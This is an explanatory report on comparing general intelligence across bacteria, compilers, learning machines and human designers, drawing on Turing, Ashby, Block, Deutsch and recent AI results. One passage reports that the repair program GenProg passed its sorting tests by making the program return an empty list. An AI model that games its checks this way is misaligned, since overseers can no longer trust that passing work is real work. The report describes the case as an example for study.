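# Can general intelligence be compared across tools, evolved organisms and human minds?

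## The question and the terms it needs

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists developed the idea to compare people. Biologists have since applied it to animals, computer scientists to programs, and some writers to microbes and to evolution itself. People dispute whether these wider comparisons are meaningful, because the systems differ so much in what they do and how they acquired their abilities. Often the systems have only clever results in common, and people disagree about how much such results reveal about what produced them.

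### Three cases

CRISPR is an immune system that many bacteria carry. When a virus attacks, proteins in the cell can insert a short piece of the virus's DNA into the bacterium's genome, alongside pieces stored earlier. The cell copies these pieces into short strands of RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. Each strand guides a cutting protein to any DNA with a matching sequence. The protein does not cut the stored pieces themselves, because it cuts only where another short sequence sits beside the match, and the stored pieces have no such sequence beside them.

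Biologists noticed the archive's odd repeated sequences in 1987 and took about twenty years to establish what they were for. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed that one such cutting protein, Cas9, needs two RNA molecules to work. They fused the two into one and found that by changing the fused molecule's sequence they could aim the protein at DNA of their choice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *A Tool for Genome Editing* (2020) recounts that engineers already had programmable DNA cutters, but these relied on proteins that were hard to design, make and validate. The bacterium therefore supplied a much handier tool of a kind engineers already had, and it worked by a mechanism nobody had thought of.

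The second case is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and reorganizes it to run faster. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) describes giving the compiler Clang a simple loop that adds up all the whole numbers below some value *v*. Clang replaced the loop with six arithmetic instructions, which Godbolt had to work through by hand before recognizing the formula *v*(*v* − 1)/2. For *v* = 1,000, those six instructions replace about a thousand additions. Godbolt, who had worked with compilers for more than twenty years, was amazed, but concedes in a footnote that the exact form of the output may be a side effect of how Clang tracks loop variables.

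The people in these two stories are the third case. They discovered the bacterial mechanism and put it to a new use, and they wrote the compiler and can work out what it has done. They can also be slower than either the bacteria or the compiler, and the things they build can surprise them. John Backus, who led the IBM team that wrote the FORTRAN compiler in the 1950s, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that the team was "often astonished" by efficient rearrangements its members would not have thought to make as programmers, even though whoever wrote each part could explain them afterwards.

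### The claim in dispute

In this report, a *feat* is a result that a person would need skill or insight to produce. Cutting up a virus at a remembered sequence and replacing a loop with a formula are both feats. A result can be a feat whether or not skill or insight actually produced it.

On one view, whoever or whatever produces the cleverer result is more intelligent. The physicist Tom Murphy comes close to this view in *The Genius of Survival* (Resilience, 2025), where he extends the word "genius" to essentially every living being, including microbes, because each does things that people can neither do nor fully explain. A human body regulates its temperature without any theory of heat, and Murphy is willing to call that knowing how. He also imagines dropping the world's highest-scoring intellectuals into a wilderness with no survival training. He thinks they would probably fail, and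 that any successes would owe more to half-remembered culture than to raw brainpower.

The opposing view is that something with little or no general intelligence can produce a clever result, so someone who holds it can admire the butterfly as much as Murphy does. In *The Wonder of Evolution*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and artificial intelligence, wants to "dispose of the idea that evolution is a wonderful designer". He writes that human engineers copying evolution's methods would be like a modern bacterium taking lessons in biochemistry from the first molecule that copied itself.

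Both camps can agree on every fact about CRISPR and still disagree about whether the quality of a result is evidence of its source's intelligence. Among humans this inference is fairly safe, since a stranger who proves a hard theorem can very probably also learn to read a contract or plan a journey. Murphy's side sees no good reason to limit the inference to our species. The other side answers that the inference depends on a link, in people, between doing one difficult thing and being able to do others, and that a bacterium may have no such link.

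### What "the microbe" refers to

"The microbe is smarter than the biochemist" contains at least four claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Read literally, it is about a single cell. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 2007 experiment in which researchers infected *Streptococcus thermophilus* with viruses and isolated the bacteria that had become resistant. These bacteria had added new pieces matching the virus to their archives, and when the researchers deleted the pieces, the bacteria lost their resistance. So a cell can, within its own lifetime, record an encounter for which its genome previously held no record. But it inherited all of its recording machinery and uses it only against foreign genetic material.

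The claim may instead be about a lineage, the line of descent to which the cell belongs. A lineage can gain an ability that no member of it ever learned. In the late 1980s biologists started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Laboratories have kept them growing ever since, for more than 68,000 generations by the count in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*. The growth medium contained citrate as a buffer. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) note in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* that *E. coli* characteristically cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present. After 15 years one population had evolved the ability to do so, and Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years it was still the only one of the twelve. If this is an achievement, it belongs to a population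 over many generations. It should therefore be compared not with one biochemist but with the whole tradition of biochemistry, which also accumulates what its members could not have found alone.

Others mean natural selection itself. The chemist Leslie Orgel's remark "Evolution is cleverer than you are" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Leslie Eleazer Orgel*) is about the process, so its truth doesn't depend on how intelligent bacteria are. *Intelligent design without a creator?* (Watson, 2017) seriously defends a version of it, using computer models to argue that evolution can learn and get better at evolving.

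Finally, the praise may be for the design. Nautilus' *Nobel Chemistry Prize Awarded for CRISPR 'Genetic Scissors'* (2020) opens with the lesson that "nature got there first", and a reader can accept this while admiring only how neat the mechanism is. Similarly, we call a proof ingenious without supposing that it could solve another problem.

The same sorting applies to "Clang is smarter than Godbolt". This claim could be about the program as it ran on one occasion, the long series of versions behind it, the engineering that produced those versions, or the formula, which is in any algebra textbook.

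Two terms help keep these apart. The *performer* is the system that carries out the feat, such as the bacterium or the running compiler. The *producing process* is whatever gave the performer its ability. For the bacterium this was natural selection, for the compiler it was engineering, and for the biochemist it was a mixture of natural selection, upbringing and schooling.

### Who designs a microbe in a laboratory?

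The last paragraph uses "producing process" rather than "designer" because "designer" is hard to apply when people deliberately breed molecules and microbes.

*Innovation by Evolution*, Frances Arnold's Nobel lecture (2018), describes how her group remade the enzyme subtilisin E to work in a solvent that normally disables it. They introduced random mutations into the gene, had microbes make the altered enzymes, tested these for activity in the solvent, kept the improved ones and repeated the cycle with more solvent. The final enzyme worked as well in 60% solvent as the original did in none, a 256-fold gain in activity. The helpful mutations lay on loops around the part of the enzyme that does the chemistry. Arnold's group could not explain how they helped, and certainly could not have planned them.

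People sometimes supply part of the solution as well as the test. *Autotrophic growth of Escherichia coli* describes an effort to produce a bacterium that would live on carbon dioxide as its only source of carbon. The researchers gave *E. coli* foreign enzymes for capturing the gas and knocked out three of its own genes, so that on certain sugars it could grow only if the new enzymes worked. They then let it evolve, and the rest of the solution came from mutation and selection. Herz, Antonovsky and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis for the adaptation of E. coli to sugar synthesis*, had examined an earlier strain that made its sugars from carbon dioxide and found that five mutations were enough for robust growth.

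The word "designer" can refer to whoever sets the goal, supplies the variants, chooses among them, or understands why the chosen one works. An engineer often does all four, so we rarely need to ask which we mean.

| Result | Who set the goal | Source of the variants | What did the picking | Did anyone foresee the solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR in wild bacteria | Nobody | Natural genetic variation | Natural selection | No |
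| *E. coli* that grows on citrate | Nobody | Mutation | Competition in the researchers' cultures | No |
| Subtilisin that tolerates solvent | Arnold's group | Random mutation of one gene | The group's activity tests | No |
| *E. coli* that lives on carbon dioxide | The researchers | Engineered genes, then mutation | Growth under conditions the researchers set | In part |
| The fused guide RNA for Cas9 | Charpentier and Doudna | Their analysis of the two natural RNAs | Their experiments | Yes |

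The first three rows are cases of *trial and error*, which means generating variants without knowing which will work and keeping those that do. Arnold's experiment differs greatly from wild evolution in having a purpose, but the search works in much the same way. People who think intelligence lies in choosing the goal will give her all the credit for the enzyme, but those who think it lies in finding the answer will wonder how much she deserves.

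### Search spaces and bits of selection

Trial and error can be easy or hopeless, depending on how many possibilities there are. The *search space* is the set of possibilities from which a solution has to come. Arnold notes that there are thousands of ways to make one change to a protein and millions of ways to make two. She adds that making a single copy of every variant that differs from the original in just 1% of its sequence would take as much material as the world weighs. The vast majority of those variants would be useless. Her group could test only a few thousand at a time, so it started with an enzyme that already worked and made one or two changes to it per round.

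We can measure how narrow a choice is by counting how many times it halves the possibilities. Suppose one of 1,024 boxes holds a prize. Keeping only the half that contains the prize leaves 512 boxes, and halving again leaves 256. One box is left after ten halvings, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so picking it out takes 10 *bits of selection*. If four of the boxes held equally good prizes, the choice would be one in 256, or 8 bits. In general, when *k* out of *N* possibilities would do, the number of bits is log₂(*N*/*k*).

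Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. A reader's comment on Malmesbury's *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, an essay about why evolved mechanisms look so unlike engineered ones, illustrates this with the video game Minecraft, which generates each world from a starting number. If a useful arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, a player would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ starting numbers, more than a million trillion trillion, to find a world with that arrangement at a chosen spot.

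The measure describes only the choice, not how anyone or anything arrived at it. Someone who opens the 1,024 boxes in random order will need about 512 tries on average, while someone who is allowed to ask questions like "is it in the left half?" will need ten questions. Both end up with the same box and the same 10 bits. The two camps disagree, among other things, about whether the gap between them is a gap in intelligence.

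### Domains, general intelligence and the questions that remain

A *domain* is a class of problems, such as defending against viruses or optimizing programs, that the same knowledge or skill helps to solve. This report's working definition of *general intelligence* is the ability to solve problems in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. The definition is deliberately loose and leaves open how many domains are enough, whether speed or efficient use of resources counts, and what makes a problem unfamiliar to a bacterium.

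Tighter definitions exist, but they favor some candidates over others. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* uses the term for such things as finding the logic of an argument, hitting on a good analogy or guessing what will happen next, and separates these from "more elementary mental processes" like recognizing a friend or tying a shoelace. Murphy counts digestion and the healing of wounds as forms of knowing. Given the same facts about microbes, the magazine's definition rules them out from the start, while Murphy's gives them a strong claim to come out ahead.

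Three questions organize the rest of the discussion.

Credit for a feat might belong to the performer, to the process that produced the performer, or partly to each. The answer may differ between a compiler and a bacterium.

Even if natural selection deserves full credit for CRISPR, we need a criterion of intelligence to judge whether natural selection is intelligent. Candidates include how few resources a system uses to reach a result, how many domains it can handle, and how it scores on tests that very different systems could all take.

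Even if people agree on a standard, it may not give a single ranking. It may put the biochemist above the bacterium in some respects and below it in others, with no agreed way to weigh those respects against each other.

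## Can a designed tool be more intelligent than its designers?

The argument that it cannot takes only a few steps:

1. A machine does only what its design makes it do.
2. The designer put everything in the design there.
3. Nobody can put an ability into a design without having that ability.
4. So a machine can do nothing that its designer cannot do.

The principle that a machine cannot outdo its designer is false if taken literally, because cranes can lift more than their designers can. Its defenders mean it only about thinking, and would say that force can come from an engine but a good idea has to come from someone capable of good ideas. In *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a selection of papers by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, the editor notes that the Argument from Design for the existence of God relies on the same principle. If a thing cannot show more design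 than its maker put into it, then living things must have a maker capable of all the design they show.

### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version of the argument in an 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) quotes her claim that the Engine has "no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that this need not hold for every possible machine. Lovelace was describing the one she knew, and she had no reason to think it could learn. Turing added that the Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any other digital computer, so if any of them can originate something, the Engine could have too.

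Others have drawn the general conclusion anyway, often by saying that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection rested on a false assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every line of a program and still not know what it will print. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

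So the step "the designer put everything in the design there" is true of the instructions, but the designer need not know what they lead to. Surprising the designer doesn't show intelligence, though, since dice and machines with loose wires also surprise us. Turing's discussion of learning machines is a better reply. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. The teacher of such a machine, he wrote, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He asked how a machine's rules could change if they already determine everything it does, and answered that some rules stay fixed while the rules the machine learns are temporary products of them. The machine still does only what its design makes it do, but that now also depends on lessons the designer may not have written.

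### Ashby's chess player

*To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, 1950) said that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, although the designer could easily weaken its play. Two years later, Ashby's *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* asked whether a machine could show more design than its designer had put into it. Winning would not be enough to show this, since a machine might win by calculating quickly and never tiring.

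Suppose the designer is a mediocre chess player who writes rules for telling good moves from bad. The rules will reject moves that look bad to a mediocre player, including some of a grandmaster's best. A rule against giving up the queen for a bishop will prevent many blunders, but it will also prevent any brilliant sacrifice of that kind. Such a machine plays as its designer would, with fewer lapses, so the argument that a machine can't outdo its designer seems right in this case.

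The same difficulty also arises outside chess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives the example of showing someone in 1517 the plans for an air conditioner. That person could not recognize the design as a good way to cool a house, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. If they had to approve every design in advance, the air conditioner would never be built.

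Ashby's solution was for the machine to try moves without the designer's approval and keep whatever leads to wins. The moves could come from a source with no built-in chess knowledge, such as a random one. The designer then needs to know only the rules and what counts as winning, which a mediocre player knows as well as a grandmaster does. The machine gets the rest of what it needs to play well from the results of play. Ashby's editor concludes that the true designer of such a machine is its human designer together with the environment that supplies it with information.

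Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) turned this into a general account of problem-solving. He argued that producing answers is easy, because any random sequence contains all of them if it is long enough. By his count, the trigonometric equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 takes 73 binary symbols to encode. If we read a molecule's turns left and right as such symbols, the molecules in a cubic centimeter of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child doodling symbols could produce it too, but would just as readily write that the sum is 2. Ashby remarked that the child becomes less productive as it learns mathematics, because it becomes selective.

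If solving a problem is selecting, the old argument becomes that a device can select only what its designer made it select, so it can do no more than the designer can. Ashby compared this to a medieval engineer's claim, based on levers and pulleys, that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker now keeps a whole factory running by shoveling coal. Energy is conserved throughout, but the burning coal releases far more energy than the stoker used to shovel it.

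Selection can work in two stages as well. Ashby imagines someone who wants a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes 1 bit of selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which takes about 15.6 bits, so a small selection leads to a much larger one. Similarly, a gardener selects only a sieve, which then picks out the stones.

Ashby had built a machine, the Homeostat, to demonstrate the idea. It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another. Each box had a needle, and the machine was at rest only when all four needles stayed near the center. If a bystander changed the connections so that the needles swung away, the machine switched to other settings until they settled again. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, and he did not know in advance which would work.

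One of the uses Ashby had in mind was managing an economy, which is far harder than keeping four needles steady, and he spent half the paper on how long the search would take. If a problem has a thousand parts with a hundred options each, testing every combination at one per second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years, and testing a million every microsecond would hardly help. But if each part can be settled on its own, there are only 100 × 1,000 options to test, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Most real problems lie somewhere between these extremes. Ashby hoped that social and economic problems would break up into enough separate parts for the method to work, but he had no proof.

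### Does the randomness do anything?

Ashby also discussed the chess player in 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, where engineers, biologists and social scientists met in New York to talk about feedback in machines and living things. Two engineers in the audience objected. Julian Bigelow said that a source of randomness adds no information, and Jerome Wiesner said that the machine could do just as well by going through the possibilities systematically.

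They were right about randomness. A generator that is equally likely to produce any of a million chess strategies does nothing to narrow them down, and neither does a list of all million. The test that follows narrows them down. In 1950 Turing had compared random and systematic search using the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while picking at random with repeats takes about 150 tries on average. Turing still thought random search would often be better for a learning machine, because it needs no record of what it has already tried and cannot get stuck at the start of a huge stretch with no solutions.

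But Ashby can keep his conclusion without the randomness, because the machine learns something from the games that its designer did not know, whether the candidates are generated at random or taken from a list. Bigelow and Wiesner corrected his account of where the new information comes from, but they did not show that the designer must already have had it.

Neither method can search all of chess blindly, so a practical machine needs to learn from each game which direction to try next. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described a checkers program that did this. Its programmer gave it a list of factors to consider, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and weights for combining them into a score for each move. From time to time the program reviewed its past games and adjusted the weights to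 fit the ones that were won. After some hours of play it was markedly better than its programmer, though it remained clumsy in the endgame because it used a single strategy throughout. Wiener thought this refuted the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

A believer could answer that the programmer had still chosen the factors, but that reply is harder to make about the program AlphaGo Zero. Unlike its predecessor AlphaGo, which started from a large store of human games of Go, AlphaGo Zero started with none. MIRI recounts that it reached a level far above the best human players after three days of playing against itself. Its designers supplied the rules, the learning method and a great deal of computing, but not an understanding of Go at that level, because nobody had one.

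So a designer can give a machine a way of getting an ability that the designer lacks. This defeats the argument in its general form, but it doesn't establish Ashby's stronger claim that such a machine's intelligence exceeds its designer's. In his own telephone example, the secretary makes a far larger selection than the caller, but looking up a number takes less thought than judging which plumber is better. Counting bits doesn't measure how easy the directory makes the choice. Ashby's editor wrote that amplifying selection amounts to amplifying intelligence only "to the extent that the essence of intelligence is selection".

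### A machine that only repeats its programmers

When a machine does something very clever, the cleverness may be somebody else's. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of this to attack the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it.

Block notes that a person can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. He imagines a large team of programmers writing down every one in which the second speaker always makes sense, perhaps keeping the replies consistent by answering as his Aunt Bertha would. They store these conversations in a machine. When someone types an opening sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences,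 and so on for the rest of the hour. The machine will seem as intelligent as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any good pun it makes.

Block says that his argument does not depend on who built the machine, so it does not rule out intelligence in every computer that people program. If we gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then showed would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it. The stored-conversation machine is different because it only repeats specific things that people have already thought of. He compares it to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. However good the games are, we can't judge from them how well that person plays chess.

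Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store answers for every possible conversation. Block accepts, for the sake of argument, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he was testing a definition, which a merely possible example can refute. This is fair, but it limits what we can infer about real machines. If storing every answer is physically impossible, a real machine that copes with any conversation must be doing something other than looking up complete answers, and we have to find out what.

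In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that Block's machine isn't intelligent but, unlike Block, thinks its linguistic behavior shows this rather than its inner workings. Their disagreement matters for how we define intelligence, but much less for how we assign credit. Even if two tools behave identically, we can still ask whether somebody had the answer before the tool produced it.

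### What a compiler contributes

A compiler is a good test because it lies somewhere between Block's machine and Ashby's. It first reads the programmer's text, checks that the text follows the rules of the language and translates it into a simpler internal code. Then it makes many passes over that code to improve it. One pass might find a program that multiplies 60 by 60 by 24 and replace the multiplication with the answer, 86,400. Another deletes calculations whose results the program never uses. The compiler then chooses machine instructions, decides which values to keep in registers (the processor's few fast storage slots) and arranges the instructions so that the processor wastes as little time as possible.

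Most of this is human knowledge in written form. Someone noticed that shifting a binary number three places to the left multiplies it by 8 and made this a rule. The compiler's achievement is to apply thousands of such rules to millions of lines of code. Some steps involve choosing among many possibilities. Finding the best use of registers in a large program is so hard that compilers generally rely on rules of thumb, which people also wrote.

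The loop that astonished Godbolt is more interesting. Clang has a routine that works out how each variable changes from one turn of a loop to the next. Here the total grows by 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. After *v* turns it equals the number of ways of picking two things out of *v*, which is *v*(*v* − 1)/2. Programmers had given the routine a general formula for totals of this kind. As far as anyone knows, they had never considered Godbolt's loop, so the result was not a stored answer of the sort Block describes. But they had supplied all the mathematics, and Clang only had to detect where it applied.

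Some programs search for better code. In 1987 Massalin described a "superoptimizer", which tries every possible sequence of machine instructions, starting with the shortest, until one does the same job as the original program. It found a way to compute a number's sign (−1, 0 or 1) in four instructions with no jumps, using a bit in which the processor records whether an addition has overflowed. This is an example of Wiesner's systematic enumeration, and it soon becomes impractical. With 50 instructions to choose from, there are about 6 million sequences of four but more than 10²⁰ sequences of twelve. In 2013 Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken got further with random changes. Their program STOKE usually kept changes that improved the code and occasionally kept ones that made it worse, to avoid getting stuck. For one routine in the encryption library OpenSSL, it produced code that ran 1.6 times as fast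 as an ordinary optimizing compiler's and slightly faster than an expert's.

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, used learning to guide the search. It treated writing a program as a game in which each move adds an instruction, and trained a neural network to play well. Its routine for sorting three numbers was one instruction shorter than the best its designers knew of, and one of the standard C++ libraries adopted its sorting code. The same year, the programmer Cassio Neri published a version of the three-number routine under the title *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. In AlphaEvolve, from 2025, Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying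 Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. It also sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%.

The credit for what Massalin's program did is easy to divide. Massalin chose the search method and the test, and the program found a trick that Massalin had not put there. Credit is harder to divide for AlphaEvolve, because its language models had learned from an enormous amount of human-written code. We cannot tell just by looking at a clever change whether the model combined familiar ideas or reproduced one from its training data. If the result beats everything on record, the model cannot have copied the whole answer, though it may have copied parts of it.

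People still beat ordinary compilers at making programs fast, partly because they are free to change the problem. A compiler has to preserve what the program does for every input the language allows. It usually won't even reorder a sum of decimal numbers without permission, because rounding could change the last digit. A programmer who knows that the last digit doesn't matter can reorder the sum, and one who knows what the program is for can replace a slow method with a fast one. Developers of video software still write the most heavily used parts by hand, in the processor's own instructions. AI coding systems can also change the problem in these ways. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), by a software engineer who uses such systems heavily, rates the best of them above 95% of software engineers at writing code.

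### Evolved robots and Deutsch's test

A rule in a compiler can often be traced to the person who wrote it. This is harder with a design that a program produced by trial and error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose programs evolve designs this way and did something the researchers did not expect.

In one case, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. They used an evolutionary program to find the fastest simulated gait for every combination of the share of time each foot spent on the ground. For the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground, which they had assumed was impossible, the program produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

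Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit to distinguish a high-pitched signal from a lower one, using a chip whose connections a computer can rearrange. After 5,000 generations the circuit worked perfectly, but it depended on peculiarities of that particular chip and on the temperature of the laboratory. When Thompson disabled some components that were not connected to the main circuit, it worked less well, because it had relied on some subtle electromagnetic effect between them. Lehman and colleagues remark that a human designer would not have considered this effect and probably would not have known how to exploit it.

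In other cases, programs met their designers' criteria in unforeseen ways without doing anything useful. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and scoring each version by how many tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and an empty list counts as in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list.

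These stories are good evidence that a search can produce designs its programmers would not have thought of, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because the organizers asked for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions. We should also be careful about calling the results creative. Lehman and colleagues call a thing creative if it is original and effective, whatever produced it. The elbow-walker meets that definition, but someone who thinks creativity requires understanding can accept the whole story and still deny that the program was creative.

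David Deutsch, a quantum physicist who writes about knowledge and computation, thinks that the creativity in evolved robots comes from the programmer. People choose the body, the kinds of movement the program can combine and the way it scores the results, and he suspects that these choices already supply most of the knowledge that walking requires. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, by onepercentrule, summarizes a test that Deutsch proposes in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The evolution would start from random numbers, so that it contained no one's ideas about walking. Deutsch expects it to fail, and grants that if it succeeded, he would have been wrong about how hard it is to make an intelligent machine.

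The elbow-walker does not pass, because its designers wrote the simulator, chose how to describe a gait and unintentionally set the problem it solved. Newer systems begin with less. A team led by Sam Kriegman used a program to design a robot that could walk across a flat surface. According to Northwestern University's *Instant Evolution*, the program did so in seconds, starting from scratch. But it could calculate from a physics simulation how changes to the body would affect the robot's walking, so the team had supplied a great deal of knowledge about motion. Thompson's circuit comes closer to what Deutsch has in mind, because it began as random settings for the chip. But its task was much simpler than walking, and Thompson had still chosen the test.

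Deutsch's test is useful for finding knowledge that a programmer has slipped in, but it is too strict as a general rule for giving credit. Humans would fail it too if we discounted everything that other people and our ancestors supplied. Turing similarly pointed out that nobody can be sure their original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted. Deutsch does not rule out originality in machines. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he argues that a generally intelligent machine should be free to make its own conjectures, but he denies that these evolved robots are an example of one.

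### Has anything designed something smarter than itself?

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet wrote an essay against the idea that machines might rapidly design smarter and smarter machines. Morning Coffee quotes the essay's claim that no human or other known intelligent entity "has ever designed anything smarter than itself". Chollet expected the same to be true of future AI systems.

Natural selection produced people, but that is a counterexample only if natural selection counts as an intelligent entity. Machines are a more direct test. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved mathematical problems, and number 728 on a public list of them is about factorials. The factorial *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The problem is whether *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! for infinitely many choices of *a*, *b* and *n*, where *a* and *b* are not too small compared with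 *n* and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than a given multiple of log *n*. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved that it does. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People had commented on an earlier attempt, and the mathematician Terence Tao noted that similar methods had already given similar results. AI systems proved harder theorems later in the year, but this one is enough to test the claim.

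Nobody could have stored this proof in the machine, because nobody had it, so the case is unlike Block's. It is also a clear exception to Lovelace's remark, if we read that as a claim about all machines, because no one at OpenAI or Harmonic knew how to order a computer to prove this theorem beyond asking it to.

Whether the proof refutes Chollet depends on what he means by "smarter". If a tool only has to solve a problem its designers had not solved, his claim was already wrong when he made it, because the checkers program had beaten its programmer nearly sixty years earlier. If it has to be more generally intelligent than they are, no single proof can refute him. OpenAI's engineers were not trying to solve problem 728, and some mathematician might have solved it in an afternoon.

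The answer also depends on who counts as the designer. Chollet emphasizes that most of our intelligence lies in our civilization rather than in our separate brains. If civilization as a whole designed GPT-5.2, the model would have to surpass all of us together to be smarter than its designer. That is a much higher standard, and it would make "smarter than its designer" hard to apply to anything. Morning Coffee instead compares a model with the individual members of the team that built it, and argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus is smarter than its designers by many measures. It asks how many of them could discuss art history, write an essay on Chaucer, pass the law school entrance exam and also write better code than most engineers.

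Chollet observes that no one has yet designed anything smarter than themselves and infers that no one can. Even if the observation is right, the inference does not follow. MIRI makes this point about evolution by noting that no animal has wheels or steel bones, because natural selection cannot easily get to them by small steps, but engineers make both.

### Better at a task, or more intelligent?

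Wiener distinguished outperforming people at a task from being more intelligent than they are. He wrote that machines often do the first even where they "do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". A compiler that improves a loop in a second is better at that task than its developers. But if a program contains a misspelled keyword, Clang will usually report an error, while one of its developers would see what the programmer meant. The developers can also learn a new programming language or learn to play Go. AlphaGo Zero can beat them at Go, but it cannot learn to compile programs.

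We could collect thousands of such tools, so that for almost every task, one of them did it better than any person. The collection would be extremely useful, but someone would still have to recognize which tool suited a new problem and notice when none of them did. A system that could make those choices itself, or handle the new problem directly, would have a better claim to general intelligence than any of the tools.

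This is why Morning Coffee's list bears on Chollet's claim in a way that the factorial proof does not. It compares one system, across very different kinds of work, with people who may each be good at only one or two of them. Someone could still ask how the system copes with a problem unlike anything in its training, or whether the comparison should count the enormous effort of building the system against it. Those questions are about what counts as intelligence, and the fact that people designed the system does not answer them.

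## Does trial and error count as intelligence? Evolution and the organisms it produces

Nobody designed *Bacillus subtilis*, a rod-shaped bacterium that lives in soil and on plant roots. Its colonies can grow out of places where the oxygen has run out, even though no cell in the colony determines where the oxygen is. Basaran, Yüce and colleagues (2022), in *Bacterial biofilms use chiral branches to escape crowded environments*, filmed colonies growing from single cells and worked out how this happens.

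### How a colony reaches oxygen

When a cell of the laboratory strain 168 divides on a nutrient-rich plate, the two daughters stay attached. After a few more divisions, the cells form a long, straight chain. As they keep lengthening, stress builds up along the chain until it buckles at one point. Time-lapse images in *Emergence of active nematics in chaining bacterial biofilms* show the first buckling at about seven hours. By 28 hours the chain had become a biofilm, a dense mat of bacteria.

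The chains also twist. Each cell adds new wall material along a right-handed spiral, which probably makes it turn slowly about its long axis as it grows. On a flat surface, friction converts the turning into a sideways bend, so the branches curve clockwise when seen from above. When Basaran and colleagues sandwiched the bacteria between two identical layers of agar, the friction above and below canceled out and the branches grew straight. Twisting also winds chains around one another into fibers. These sometimes snap, and a broken end can start a new branch.

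The researchers then covered the plates with glass, so that oxygen could enter only from the sides. The crowded center of each colony used up its oxygen and stopped growing. The branches were sparse enough to retain some oxygen, so they kept growing outward and the colony took on a starfish shape. Another strain, 3610, whose cells separate after dividing under these conditions, formed compact colonies that had stalled by about 15 hours. In another test, a single chain-forming cell started inside a U-shaped wall of 3610 bacteria that were consuming the oxygen around it. Its descendants grew toward the open end.

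Chains grow where there is oxygen and stall where there isn't, so no cell needs to locate the open end. This is why Basaran and colleagues call the tracking passive. *B. subtilis* also has an active method, which it uses when swimming. According to *Direct measurement of the aerotactic response in a bacterial suspension* (2022), swimming bacteria detect oxygen with receptors and adjust their flagella, the rotating filaments that propel them. *Density-Dependent Transition in Bacterial Self-Organization Driven by Confinement and Aerotaxis* (2026) reports *B. subtilis* gathering in this way on the side of a well where oxygen came in.

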